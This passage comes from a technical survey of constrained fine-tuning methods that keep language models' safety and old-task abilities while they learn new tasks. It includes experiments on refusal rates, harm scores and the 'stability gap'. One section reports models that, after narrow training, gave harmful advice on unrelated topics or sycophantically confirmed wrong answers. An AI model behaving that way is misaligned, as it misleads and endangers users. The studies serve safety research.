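Okanohara distinguishes compatibility from reachability. The old-task limit and the new-task requirement are compatible if some model meets both, and such a model is reachable if the permitted training can produce it. A separate choice is whether the limit applies only to the finished model or to every model along the way. In one of Okanohara's examples, a model drifts away from its starting weights and then returns to them. With zero tolerance, it meets the limit at the beginning and the end but breaks it at every moment in between.

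Training sometimes has to break a limit to reach a good solution. Let the old task's loss be 32θ²(1 − θ)², which is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and rises to 2 halfway between them. The target loss is again (θ − 1)², and the old task's loss may not exceed 0.1. Both losses are zero at θ = 1, but gradual training from θ = 0 that never breaks the limit has to stop at about θ = 0.06, where the target loss is still 0.88. A network with many weights may have a path around such a barrier, though training may not find it.

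Certified boxes keep the model within the limit throughout training, and gradient projection is meant to do the same, whereas multipliers allow the model to exceed the limit temporarily. These temporary violations matter if the system keeps learning while people use it, but not if the developer releases only the finished model.

Temporary violations are common and are known as the stability gap. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the gap as a drop in performance on old tasks immediately after training switches to a new one, from which the model may partly recover. Phasing in the new examples reduced the drop. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), the same pattern occurs when language models continue pretraining on new text. A developer who stops a run at its first violation may therefore discard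 a model that would have met its limits by the end of training.

Training can also miss a compatible solution because of the path the weights take. In another of Okanohara's examples, a model has two weights, x and z, both starting at zero. The old task's loss is z²/2 and the new task's is (x + z − 1)²/2, so x = 1, z = 0 gives zero loss on both tasks. Gradient descent on the new task alone moves both weights. If x has a learning rate one-fifth of z's, training ends at x = 1/6 and z = 5/6, with an old-task loss of 0.35. In this example, adding any positive multiple of the old task's loss to the training loss fixes the problem by making x = 1, z = 0 the only minimum.

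A limited training budget can also make the joint solution unreachable. Suppose that moving the two weights takes an effort of 4x² + z². Learning the new task perfectly then takes an effort of at least 0.8, and the solution that requires this minimum, x = 0.2 and z = 0.8, leaves an old-task loss of 0.32. An effort of 1.25 can reduce that loss to 0.125, and eliminating it takes an effort of 4. A tolerance of 0.1 would therefore be infeasible with a budget of 1.25 but feasible with a large enough one. This is an idealised model of training, and Okanohara does not claim that it predicts what happens in real networks.

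### Infeasible, or just not found

When a run ends with violations, either the limits conflict or the optimiser has failed to find a feasible model. The barrier example shows how similar the two can look. Both losses must be at most 0.1, and training starts at θ = 0 with both multipliers at 1 and raises them in small steps. It settles near θ = 0.116, where the old task's loss is 0.24 above its limit and the target loss is 0.68 above its limit. Both multipliers then grow forever, just as they do when the limits conflict, although θ = 1 meets both limits.

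*An Inexact First-order Method for Constrained Nonlinear Optimization* (2018) calls a point an infeasible stationary point if it violates the constraints and no small change reduces the total violation. No model near such a point meets all the constraints, but models further away might. The optimisation method in *A one-phase interior point method for nonconvex optimization* (2018) includes a stopping test that proves infeasibility everywhere if the problem is convex, but only locally if it is not. Other guarantees rule out such points by assumption. For example, *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) guarantees a feasible result from an infeasible start, but only if some direction always reduces the violation until the model meets the constraint.

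A single model that meets every constraint shows that they can all be met, however the developer finds it. A different random seed, a larger learning rate or joint training on old and new data might produce such a model. Separate models that each meet one constraint are not enough, because θ = 0 and θ = 1 do that in the two-task example even though no θ meets both.

It is harder to prove that no model meets all the constraints than to prove that one does. Contradictory labels can prove it. Another way is to find nonnegative weights for which every possible model's weighted sum of losses exceeds the same weighted sum of the limits. Training a neural network cannot prove this, because another run might reach a lower sum.

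A developer usually has to settle for weaker evidence. One useful test is to drop the target objective and train only to reduce the violations, from several starting points. If every run ends with about the same violations of the same limits, a real conflict becomes more likely. If the results vary widely, the optimiser is a better suspect. Repeating the test with a larger model can show whether capacity is the problem. The course of training gives clues too:

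| Violations | Multipliers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Settle above zero | Rise at a steady rate | Conflicting limits, or a local trap |
| Shrink towards zero | Rise more and more slowly | A feasible model exists, but with no margin |
| Alternate between limits | Fluctuate within a range | Only a mixture of models meets the limits, or the steps are too large |
| Still falling when the run ends | Still rising | The run was too short, or the multiplier steps too small |

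All of this assumes that the limits are not too tight to verify with the available test questions.

### Letting training relax the limits

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training decide how far to relax each limit, at a price that the developer sets. If s_i(θ) is the excess over limit i, the problem becomes

minimise L_target(θ) + h(u) subject to s_i(θ) ≤ u_i and u_i ≥ 0 for every i,

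where u_i is the relaxation of limit i and h(u) is the total price. Relaxing a limit usually lowers the target loss by less and less per unit, while a suitable h makes each further unit more expensive. Training should stop relaxing where the two rates are equal. Since the multiplier is the rate at which the target loss falls, the condition is

∂h/∂u_i = λ_i.

For the price (β/2) · Σ u_i², this gives u_i = λ_i/β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows. Limits with higher multipliers therefore loosen more. In practice, training updates the relaxations along with the weights and multipliers:

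- u_i ← max(0, u_i − η_u · (βu_i − λ_i))
- λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η_d · (s_i(θ) − u_i))

In the two-task example, each relaxation settles at 0.09. Both limits therefore loosen from 0.16 to 0.25, and the multipliers level off at 0.09β instead of growing forever. Hounie and colleagues proved in 2023 that such a balance exists even if the original limits cannot all be met, provided the best target loss is a convex function of the relaxations.

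But the method also loosens limits that a model could have met. The next table uses the earlier problem with one limit, θ² ≤ 0.04, where the multiplier is 4 without relaxation.

| β | Old-task loss allowed | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | 0.040 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.177 | 0.34 |

With β = 10, the developer asks for a limit of 0.04, but the limit actually applied is more than four times as loose, even though the original was feasible. The developer can't predict this from β alone, because the relaxation also depends on how hard the limit is to meet.

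The 2023 experiments show the same trade-off between groups of users. In federated learning, many clients with separate data train one shared model. These experiments required each client's loss to stay close to the average. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under strict and relaxed limits, then compared clients of equal rank. Across four image-classification settings, 77% to 94% of ranks were more accurate under the relaxed limits, by at most 4.8 points. The worst-affected rank in each setting lost 9 to 23 points. Clients with more data from rare classes had the limits that were hardest to meet, and they received the largest relaxations.

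The limit that most restricts a language model's improvement in the target domain might be the one that protects its refusal of harmful requests. If the penalty for relaxing each limit were the same, that limit would be relaxed the most. A developer can set a higher penalty for relaxing it or not allow it to be relaxed at all, but ruling out relaxation for too many limits can make the problem infeasible again.

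Relaxing the limits can help when they were badly chosen. In a test with shifted handwritten digits, a model without constraints scored 94.6%. The score fell to 93.7% with the same strict limit for several kinds of image change, and rose to 95.2% with relaxed limits.

When every example has its own limit, the method does not need to store a separate relaxation for each. With a quadratic penalty on relaxation, Ramirez and colleagues build the relaxation into the multiplier's update by subtracting a small share of the multiplier's current value each time. In the age-prediction task, the penalty that worked best on the training data lowered the average squared error to 0.01 and the largest to 0.30, both better than ordinary training. A penalty ten times smaller raised the largest error to 2.58. They found that a wide range of penalties worked well, but warn that finding a suitable one may take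 extensive tuning.

### Capping the multipliers

A simpler remedy is to clip each multiplier at a maximum value γ. Boero and colleagues prove that the clipped dual problem is also the dual of a relaxed problem, in which loosening a limit adds a penalty of γ per unit. Because the penalty per unit is constant, training loosens only limits whose multipliers would otherwise exceed γ, whereas the quadratic penalty loosens every limit that restricts the target, if only slightly. In the one-weight problem with a tolerance of 0.04, a cap of 5 changes nothing, because the multiplier only needs to reach 4. A cap of 1 gives θ = 0.5 and an old-task loss of 0.25, more than six times the tolerance.

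Capping multipliers is particularly useful when each example has its own limit, because rare examples can produce very large multipliers even when all the constraints can be met. Boero and colleagues give the example of minimising (θ − 1)² while keeping θ no larger than x, for every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0. With N training examples, only the smallest x restricts θ, and its multiplier is close to 2N if the Lagrangian averages over examples. With 1,000 examples, that multiplier is about 2,000. If the example with the smallest x is mislabelled, it can distort the whole model. A lower cap makes the result depend less on which rare examples are in the training set, but allows larger violations.

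A multiplier that stays at its cap acts as a fixed penalty coefficient and no longer enforces its limit. *CAPO* (2026), which uses primal-dual updates to improve the written instructions of AI agents, notes that the usual optimality conditions hold only if the cap is high enough to include the best multipliers. A developer who clips multipliers should therefore report which ones reached the cap and measure how far the model exceeds the corresponding limits.

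### Returning the starting model

If the limits are all relative to the starting model, the developer can always keep that model but gives up any gain in the target domain. The table compares this option with other responses to the two-task conflict, where the limit on each loss was 0.16.

| Response | θ | Old-task loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Enforce only the old-task limit | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
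| Relax both limits equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Enforce only the target requirement | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

*Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (2020) proposes finding the best model among those with the smallest violation. In this example, that model is θ = 0.5 if the two violations are weighted equally and the penalty grows faster than the violation. This compromise is reasonable between two preferences, but poor if the old-task limit is a safety requirement.

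When protection must come first, the developer can leave the required gain out of the training problem and check after training whether the model achieved it. In this case, training stops at θ = 0.4, where the target loss is 0.36, above the required 0.16, so the starting model stays in use. Knowing how far the best protected model fell short can help the developer decide whether to try a larger model, better data or a looser tolerance. If the starting model itself falls below an absolute floor, the developer may have to withdraw it.

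## Training experiments with constraints on losses and probabilities

The guarantees for multipliers and projection depend on conditions that large language models don't fully meet, so researchers have to test how well a limit works in practice. The limits in this section mostly apply to losses or probabilities on a stored set of examples, because training can control those directly. Developers usually care about a broader ability that the examples represent, such as refusing harmful requests of every kind, and several of the experiments also test whether the limits protect that broader ability.

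### A limit on the share of examples that get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their chance constraint on fine-tuning data that contained harmful answers. The constraint allows the loss to exceed the reference model's by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. A rise of 0.1 makes the whole safe answer about 10% less likely.

A share has no useful gradient, so they replace the count for each example (1 if it exceeds the limit, 0 if not) with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

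max(0, 1 + β(Δ_j − τ)).

Here Δ_j is the rise in loss on example j, τ is the threshold of 0.1, and β sets the ramp's slope. The constraint function g(θ) is the average of the ramp over all examples minus the permitted 5%, and it must not exceed zero.

Their main experiments use β = 10. With τ = 0.1, the ramp is then 10 · Δ_j for examples that got worse and zero for the rest, so training limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is much stricter than the original constraint. If the loss rose by 0.01 on every example, none would pass the threshold of 0.1, but the ramp would average 0.1, twice the permitted 0.05. The ramp also depends on the size of each violation, which a limit on the share of violations ignores. If the loss rose by 4.0 on one example in 100, the ramp would average at least 0.4.

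Some other settings make the reference model infeasible. With τ = 0 and β = 10, the ramp equals 1 for an unchanged example, so the reference model's average is 1 and training must make nearly every safe answer more likely than before. In a test of different settings, τ = 0 led to slightly less harm than τ = 0.2, but the difference was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

### A gradient filter that uses the remaining tolerance

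Unlike Gradient Episodic Memory, the filter that Entesari and Fazlyab use corrects a step only if it would use up the remaining tolerance too fast. It looks for the direction d closest to the ordinary training direction −∇L_target that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κ · g(θ),

where κ is a positive constant. When the model is well within the limit, g is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so g may rise. At the limit it may not rise, and beyond the limit it must fall. The solution is

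d = −∇L_target − λ · ∇g, with λ = max(0, −∇g · ∇L_target + κ · g) / ‖∇g‖².

Apart from the term κ · g, this is the correction that Gradient Episodic Memory makes for one old task. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate, so that a single step can use up the remaining tolerance but not exceed it. The table applies the filter to the earlier two-weight example, with a target gradient of (1, 2), a constraint gradient of (1, −2) and a step size of 0.01.

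| g before the step | λ | Change in target loss | g after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.02 |
| −0.02 | 0.2 | −0.044 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.032 | 0 |
| +0.01 | 0.8 | −0.026 | 0 |

The last row shows a second advantage over Gradient Episodic Memory: the filter brings the model back after a violation.

These figures are first-order approximations, and the filter keeps the model within the limit only if it uses the exact values of g and its gradient. In the experiments, it estimated both from ten safety examples per step. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to allow for the sampling noise. Training also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the weights didn't move exactly in the filtered direction.

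### What the limit preserved

The experiments used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was first trained on 5,000 prompts with answers labelled safe. This produced the reference model, and the same 5,000 pairs were then used as the safety examples in the constraint. Each model was then fine-tuned for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, half from the target task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The target tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

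The models answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The harm score is the share of answers with a probability above 0.4. The table shows the harm score and then the accuracy on GSM8K, both in per cent. The last two columns are averages over three random seeds.

| | Original model | Reference model | Plain fine-tuning | With the constraint |
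|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0, 28.0 | 35.0, 17.0 | 63.7, 63.3 | 36.0, 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4, 38.0 | 54.6, 25.0 | 68.1, 30.0 | 54.8, 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3, 18.5 | 78.6, 17.5 | 89.4, 35.5 | 79.4, 26.8 |

The constraint kept the harm score within a point of the reference model's in all three cases, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points over the reference. On the smallest model, this accuracy gain was only about a fifth of the gain from plain fine-tuning. Results also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11 points for that model's accuracy.

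On two of the three models, the reference was more harmful than the original. Training on the safe answers had raised the harm score from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama. A limit set relative to that reference allows this added harm, so a run can meet the limit and still produce a model worse than the original. This happened with Qwen-3.5-9B, where the constrained model was less accurate and more harmful than the original. Measuring losses from the original model, or adding an absolute floor, would have exposed the problem.

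The accuracy figures warrant some caution too. They are low for models of this generation, perhaps because the test cut answers off after 256 tokens. If so, part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from the models learning to answer briefly.

On the two classification tasks, where accuracy was already high, the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. With the constraint, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on sentiment was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% under plain fine-tuning, and its harm score was 34.0%, compared with 54.6%.

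The effect on the worst answers was less consistent. On Qwen-3.5-9B the harm score stayed level, but the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task. AsFT, which penalises movement away from the direction of the earlier safety training, kept it between 0.80 and 0.81. Entesari and Fazlyab report harm in generated answers rather than the share of safety examples over the limit, so the results don't show directly whether the constraint held.

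Some competing methods kept harm equally low on GSM8K but learned almost nothing. AsFT and SafeLoRA left Qwen-3.5-4B at about 14% accuracy, below the reference model. SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the target gradient and a safety gradient, reached 54.2% accuracy with a harm score of 49.5%. With only 5% harmful data, SafeGrad scored 62.3% with harm at 41.5%, while the constrained run scored 39.5% with harm at 38.6%. The constraint therefore lowered accuracy by 23 points relative to SafeGrad and harm by only 3. A developer with a firm limit on harm might accept that tradeoff, but one who merely prefers less harm probably would not.

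The filter roughly doubles the time per step because it needs a separate gradient for the safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore also tried primal-dual training, which needs only one combined gradient. The two methods gave similar results on the classification tasks. On GSM8K, the harm score was 38.0% with primal-dual training and 30.3% with the filter. But the filter's accuracy in this comparison was only 14.0%, about half its average in the main experiment, so the harm score may be lower partly because the model learned less.

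### One limit for every example

Hounie and colleagues put a separate limit on each example and gave each its own multiplier. They used an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term to the usual one. If v_i is the amount by which example i exceeds its limit and α is a fixed positive number, the loss to minimise is the average over examples of

target loss + α · max(0, v_i + λ_i/2α)² − λ_i²/4α.

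In the gradient, example i's constraint then has a weight of max(0, λ_i + 2α · v_i), instead of the λ_i it has in the ordinary Lagrangian. With α = 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, an example that exceeds its limit by 0.3 immediately gets a weight of 1.1. An example that is 0.1 inside its limit gets 0.3, and one that is 0.25 or more inside gets 0.

The quadratic term can also select models that no ordinary multiplier would, such as run C in the earlier three-run example. With α = 0.1 and a multiplier of 1, the augmented scores are 10.4 for A, 11.9 for B and 12 for C. C is exactly at the limit, so the multiplier stays at 1 and training can converge to C.

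The multipliers add little computation, because each training step updates only those for the examples in the current batch, and the updates need no further passes through the model. In a test on ranking search results, the augmented version was also easier to tune. Its ranking score stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 when the multiplier's step size varied from 0.001 to 0.1, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian's score fell from 0.71 at a step size of 1 to 0.49 at 0.001.

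Hounie and colleagues tried limits on every example in three settings:

- Ranking: prefer short passages in search results, provided that the right passage scores higher than each of nine wrong ones by a set margin.
- Tool use: stay close to a model trained to call software tools, while giving the right behaviour (calling a tool, asking for missing information or saying that no tool fits) a high probability and wrong behaviours a low one.
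- Safety: stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on ordinary instructions, while giving a refusal a high probability on every unsafe prompt and a low one on every safe prompt.

The models were small, from a ranking model based on ModernBERT to a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the average constraint value among the worst 5% of test examples, in units that differ between rows.

| | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on every example |
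|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Tool use | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The reduction was largest for ranking, because the other methods met the constraint on easy examples by huge margins, which offset shortfalls on the hard ones. In one run with a limit on the average, the right passage beat the required margin by an average of 117, but fell short by an average of 119 on the worst 5% of examples. Tightening the average limit did not reduce this shortfall. The heaviest fixed penalty reduced it to 21, but the rankings were much poorer. With a limit on each example, the model ranked the right passage about as high as a model trained only for relevance, and placed shorter passages near the top.

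For tool use, the tail shrank by about half, but the benefit was more modest. On Llama-3.2-1B, replacing a limit on the average with limits on every example raised the score for asking follow-up questions from 60 to 77 but lowered the score for recognising impossible requests from 87 to 79. Performance became more even across request types. CPO, a standard preference-training method, still scored slightly higher overall, at 80.1 to 78.5. On a second model, training with limits on every example scored higher than CPO, at 83.5 to 78.7.

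In the safety test, a model trained with a limit on every example refused 99.8% of unsafe prompts. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred its answers to the base model's 45.0% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. A model trained with a limit on the average across examples refused 100% of unsafe prompts, but its answers were preferred only 41.2% of the time. Across repeated runs, a classifier labeled 96% of answers harmless under limits on every example (standard deviation 2 points) and 78% under the average limit (standard deviation 30 points). Treating examples more uniformly may therefore also make the outcome of a run more predictable.

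Letting training relax the limits recovered helpfulness but made the model much less safe. As the penalty for relaxation fell, the refusal rate dropped from 99.8% to 73.0%, 49.3% and 21.0%, while the win rate rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, 48.4% and 49.9%. None of the three relaxed models would suit a developer who needs nearly every unsafe prompt refused. At moderate safety levels, relaxation did not clearly beat an average limit. A model trained with an average limit refused 70.0% of unsafe prompts, close to the 73.0% of one relaxed model. Its win rate was lower, at 44.2% compared with 46.8%, but the classifier judged 88.0% of its answers to a second set of prompts harmless, compared with 76.6% for the relaxed model.

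### Barriers, restricted updates and conditional penalties

A developer can also build the limit into the objective without updating a multiplier. In *L3Ms* (2025), Dhillon, Shi and colleagues fine-tune a language model on a task while requiring it to meet other conditions, such as producing answers of a given length. They use logarithmic barriers. If s(θ) is the excess over a limit, a barrier changes the objective to

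L_target(θ) − μ · log(−s(θ)),

where μ is a small positive number. The barrier grows without bound as the remaining tolerance shrinks to zero, so training stays inside the limit if its steps are small enough. In the one-weight example with a tolerance of 0.25, the best feasible weight is 0.5. A barrier with μ = 0.1 stops at 0.42, and one with μ = 0.01 stops at 0.49. It acts like a multiplier equal to μ divided by the remaining tolerance, which comes to 1.04 in the second case, close to the correct value of 1. A plain barrier needs a strictly feasible starting model, because the logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit.

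CurvDelta, by Xiao and colleagues, restricts the directions the weights can move. It uses 256 samples of general web text to estimate how sharply the KL divergence from the original model curves in each direction, then removes the sharply curved directions from the update. Computing the curvature for every combination of weights would be impossible in a large model, so CurvDelta approximates each layer's curvature as the product of an input factor and an output factor.

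Suppose one layer has two output directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and two input directions with curvatures of 5 and 0.2. Their combinations have curvatures of 50, 2, 0.5 and 0.02. CurvDelta drops the leading directions of each factor, which leaves only the combination with curvature 0.02. This discards the combination with curvature 0.5 as well, but makes the method cheap enough for large models. If P_out and P_in are the projections that remove the leading directions, the change to a layer's weights is

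ΔW = P_out · δ · P_in,

and training can adjust δ freely. With κ_l for the largest curvature left in layer l, the approximate KL divergence is at most

½ · Σ κ_l · ‖ΔW_l‖².

The bound is a real limit only if the size of the change is also kept small. CurvDelta's training procedure does not cap that size, which depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, so a developer cannot set a tolerance and rely on the method to stay within it. Xiao and colleagues also found that the measured divergence was larger in scale than the approximation predicted, although the two rose and fell together.

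Even without a strict limit, the restriction protected much of the model's general knowledge. The table shows the average percentage score on two target tests, in either mathematics or programming, followed by the average on three general knowledge tests.

| Target and model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Replay | CurvDelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-1B | 0.0, 24.2 | 21.3, 18.1 | 21.6, 14.4 | 21.2, 22.9 |
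| Mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 0.0, 45.6 | 36.0, 31.7 | 36.6, 42.5 | 34.7, 41.8 |
| Programming, Gemma-3-1B | 7.1, 24.2 | 20.0, 21.6 | 19.1, 23.1 | 19.7, 23.7 |
| Programming, Llama-2-7B | 15.9, 45.6 | 38.5, 40.4 | 40.3, 40.8 | 40.5, 44.4 |

CurvDelta retained more general knowledge than plain fine-tuning in all four cases, usually with little or no loss on the target. Replaying the web text did slightly better on both measures when Llama learned mathematics, but on Gemma it retained less general knowledge than plain fine-tuning. General knowledge was tested with factual questions, while CurvDelta used only web text to protect it, so the protection carried over to a different kind of task here.

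Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with a version that projects each gradient onto the same directions before passing it to Adam, an optimiser closely related to AdamW. In a test where the model had to forget chosen facts, the model trained with projected gradients forgot them less well and lost more general ability, because Adam's rescaling moved the weights out of the permitted directions. The gradient filter in the chance-constraint experiments has the same problem.

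An earlier method, FlipGuard (Zhu et al., 2024), adds a KL penalty to two common kinds of preference training, PPO and DPO, applying it only to examples where the new model does worse than the old one. For DPO, an example counts as worse if the log-probability of its preferred answer has fallen by more than ε, which is the same test the chance constraint applies to safe answers. But FlipGuard multiplies the penalty by a fixed coefficient, so it doesn't enforce a chosen flip rate.

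When Mistral 7B was trained with DPO on a general preference dataset and judged by GPT-4 Turbo, FlipGuard, which applies its penalty selectively, lowered the negative flip rate from 39.9% to 31.9%. Applying a similar penalty to every example lowered the rate almost as much, to 32.2%, but fewer answers improved (41.5%, compared with 45.9% with FlipGuard).

With the preference data, FlipGuard unevenly protected abilities it did not target. DPO cut the model's GSM8K score from 39.9% to 5.5%, while the score was 24.7% with FlipGuard. The MMLU score fell from 61.0% to 55.5% under DPO, with or without FlipGuard.

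### From the protected examples to the ability behind them

Entesari and Fazlyab also used their filter when fine-tuning from a safer reference model, trained with Antibody. They kept the safety examples, the tolerance and the fine-tuning data the same. When training started from the ordinary reference, the average harm score ended within 1 point of the reference's in all nine combinations of model and task. When it started from the safer reference, the score rose by 12 to 22 points. On Qwen-3.5-4B, it rose from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8%. Those models were no safer than the ones fine-tuned from the ordinary reference, whose own score was 35.0%.

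They suggest that the loss on the safety examples does not capture all the safety that Antibody had added. They also did not retune the tolerance for the new reference, and a tighter one might have preserved more. The same limit on the same dataset protected one model's behaviour almost completely but failed to protect another's, so a developer can't assume that a tolerance tuned on one model will work for its successor.

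Hounie and colleagues report two cases in which their method failed. On one safety dataset, limits on every example changed the training losses, but the distribution of losses on new examples was almost identical to that of other methods. On a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, their method ranked the preferred answer higher on 5% more of the training examples than a standard method did. On test examples, the limits still shifted the probabilities, which stood in for accuracy, but the two methods got the same number right.

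*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of keeping a model's good behaviour while training it on a narrow task, using only a small protected dataset that did not cover all the situations where the behaviour might fail. The methods included mixing the protected data into training, a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs on that data close to the original model's, gradient projection, and a penalty on changes to internal representations.

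In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from examples of harmful medical advice. This training alone also makes the model give bad answers on unrelated subjects. The aim was to confine the change to medicine, as a controlled test of whether training can contain a behaviour. The protected data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the other experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model got better at mathematics, but also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, including on geography and medicine. Here the protected data showed the assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities.

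Models trained with the protected data mixed in fitted those examples but still behaved badly elsewhere, and giving the data enough weight to prevent this harmed learning of the target task. The simple KL penalty worked better than mixing and better than the more elaborate methods, although every method traded some learning for some protection. A separate group of researchers also found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same medical data. The evidence from the mathematics experiment is weaker because results varied widely between runs.

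A plausible reason for the difference is that mixing trains the model to make the given answers ever more likely, which it can do by memorising them. A KL penalty is already at its minimum when the model has not changed. It also compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so each example carries more information about the behaviour to preserve. But it still applies only to the prompts on which it is computed.

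The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In the mathematics experiment, protected examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that topic, but examples on more distant subjects did not. In the medical experiment, a more varied safety dataset worked better than the original one.

Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simpler task, where a model had to name a colour given a point and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as positive emotions. After the model had learned the rule perfectly, they retrained it with changed answers for positive emotions only, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category to the training data restored the right answers for that word but barely helped with the other categories. Adding five words from a single category improved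 accuracy on categories absent from the added data. A protected set can therefore preserve accuracy beyond its own examples, although a very narrow set may do little of this.

For a capability like refusing harmful requests, the protected set should cover many kinds of request, and the developer should hold out some other kinds entirely for testing. Testing on new prompts of the protected kinds would show whether the model had memorised the protected examples, but not whether the protection extends to kinds of request that the developer did not think to include.

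## Training experiments with constraints on measured accuracy and reward

A developer who limits a loss has to guess how far it can rise before accuracy suffers. With reinforcement learning, the developer can avoid this guess by constraining accuracy directly. When a checker marks the model's answers right or wrong, the developer can use the marks to measure the current accuracy and estimate its gradient.

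### Estimating a gradient from right-or-wrong marks

A small change to the weights doesn't alter the mark of any given answer, but it does alter how likely the model is to write that answer. Let R(y) be 1 if answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected accuracy on prompt x is

J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) · R(y),

summed over every possible answer. This varies smoothly with the weights, because the probabilities do. The marks don't depend on the weights, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

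∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y|x).

The last expression is an average over answers that the model itself writes. Training can therefore estimate it from a group of G sampled answers:

∇J ≈ (1/G) · Σ (R(y_i) − b) · ∇log π(y_i|x).

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces noise in the gradient estimate. A fixed b doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Using the group's own average reward as b shrinks the estimate slightly but doesn't change its average direction.

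Suppose a model has one weight w and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), currently 0.75. The true slope of its accuracy is p(1 − p) = 0.1875. As w increases, the log-probability of the right answer rises at a rate of 0.25 and that of the wrong answer falls at a rate of 0.75. If six of eight sampled answers are right, b is 0.75 and the estimate is

(6 × 0.25 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.75) / 8 = 0.1875.

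Other samples would give higher or lower estimates.

With this estimator, the model and multiplier updates can use the same score, so training no longer needs the proxy-Lagrangian's smooth proxy. Measuring the score on the training prompts requires no extra answers because the model has already answered them, but prompts from another domain would still need new answers.

A group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the estimate once the baseline is subtracted. The estimate is also for randomly sampled answers, so a product that always picks the most likely token may have a different accuracy.

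### Switching between two aims

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* applies the estimator to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Its method, CRT, makes answers as short as possible while keeping accuracy within ε of the reference model's. It adapts a 2021 reinforcement learning method that has no multipliers. At each step, the current model and the reference model answer the same batch of training problems, and then:

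- if the current model's accuracy is below the reference's by more than ε + η, the step raises accuracy and ignores length
- otherwise, the step shortens answers and ignores accuracy

The slack η prevents switching over trivial differences, but it also loosens the limit. With a reference accuracy of 80%, an ε of 2 points and an η of 1 point, training continues to shorten answers at 77.5% accuracy, although the nominal limit is 78%. With 128 problems and 16 answers to each, chance variation in the answers alone gives the measured gap a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. A false alarm does little harm, since it only diverts one training step to accuracy.

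Once answers stop getting shorter, a second stage swaps the objective and the constraint, maximising accuracy while keeping length near the level the first stage reached.

The experiments trained two models, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B, on the problems in GSM8K and MATH. The table shows percentage accuracy and average tokens per answer before and after training. The last four tests are mathematics exams and competitions outside the training data.

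| Test | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek tokens | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.4 → 84.6 | 1,869 → 1,172 | 92.2 → 90.2 | 310 → 222 |
| MATH500 | 85.2 → 86.1 | 4,987 → 3,826 | 85.6 → 82.9 | 1,113 → 790 |
| SAT Math | 89.8 → 93.2 | 1,373 → 1,582 | 99.0 → 98.8 | 1,260 → 318 |
| AMC23 | 69.8 → 74.4 | 8,634 → 6,934 | 69.4 → 64.1 | 1,895 → 1,387 |
| AIME24 | 30.4 → 28.5 | 14,044 → 12,674 | 24.4 → 20.2 | 6,382 → 3,264 |
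| OlympiadBench | 13.3 → 13.6 | 15,527 → 13,956 | 24.0 → 21.7 | 3,876 → 2,188 |

On the DeepSeek model, CRT cut tokens by 27% on the first two tests and 11% on the others, and accuracy fell only on AIME24. On Qwen3-4B, it cut tokens by 45% overall, but accuracy fell on all six tests, by an average of 2.8 points. The paper gives no value for ε, so it is unclear whether these losses exceeded the intended limit.

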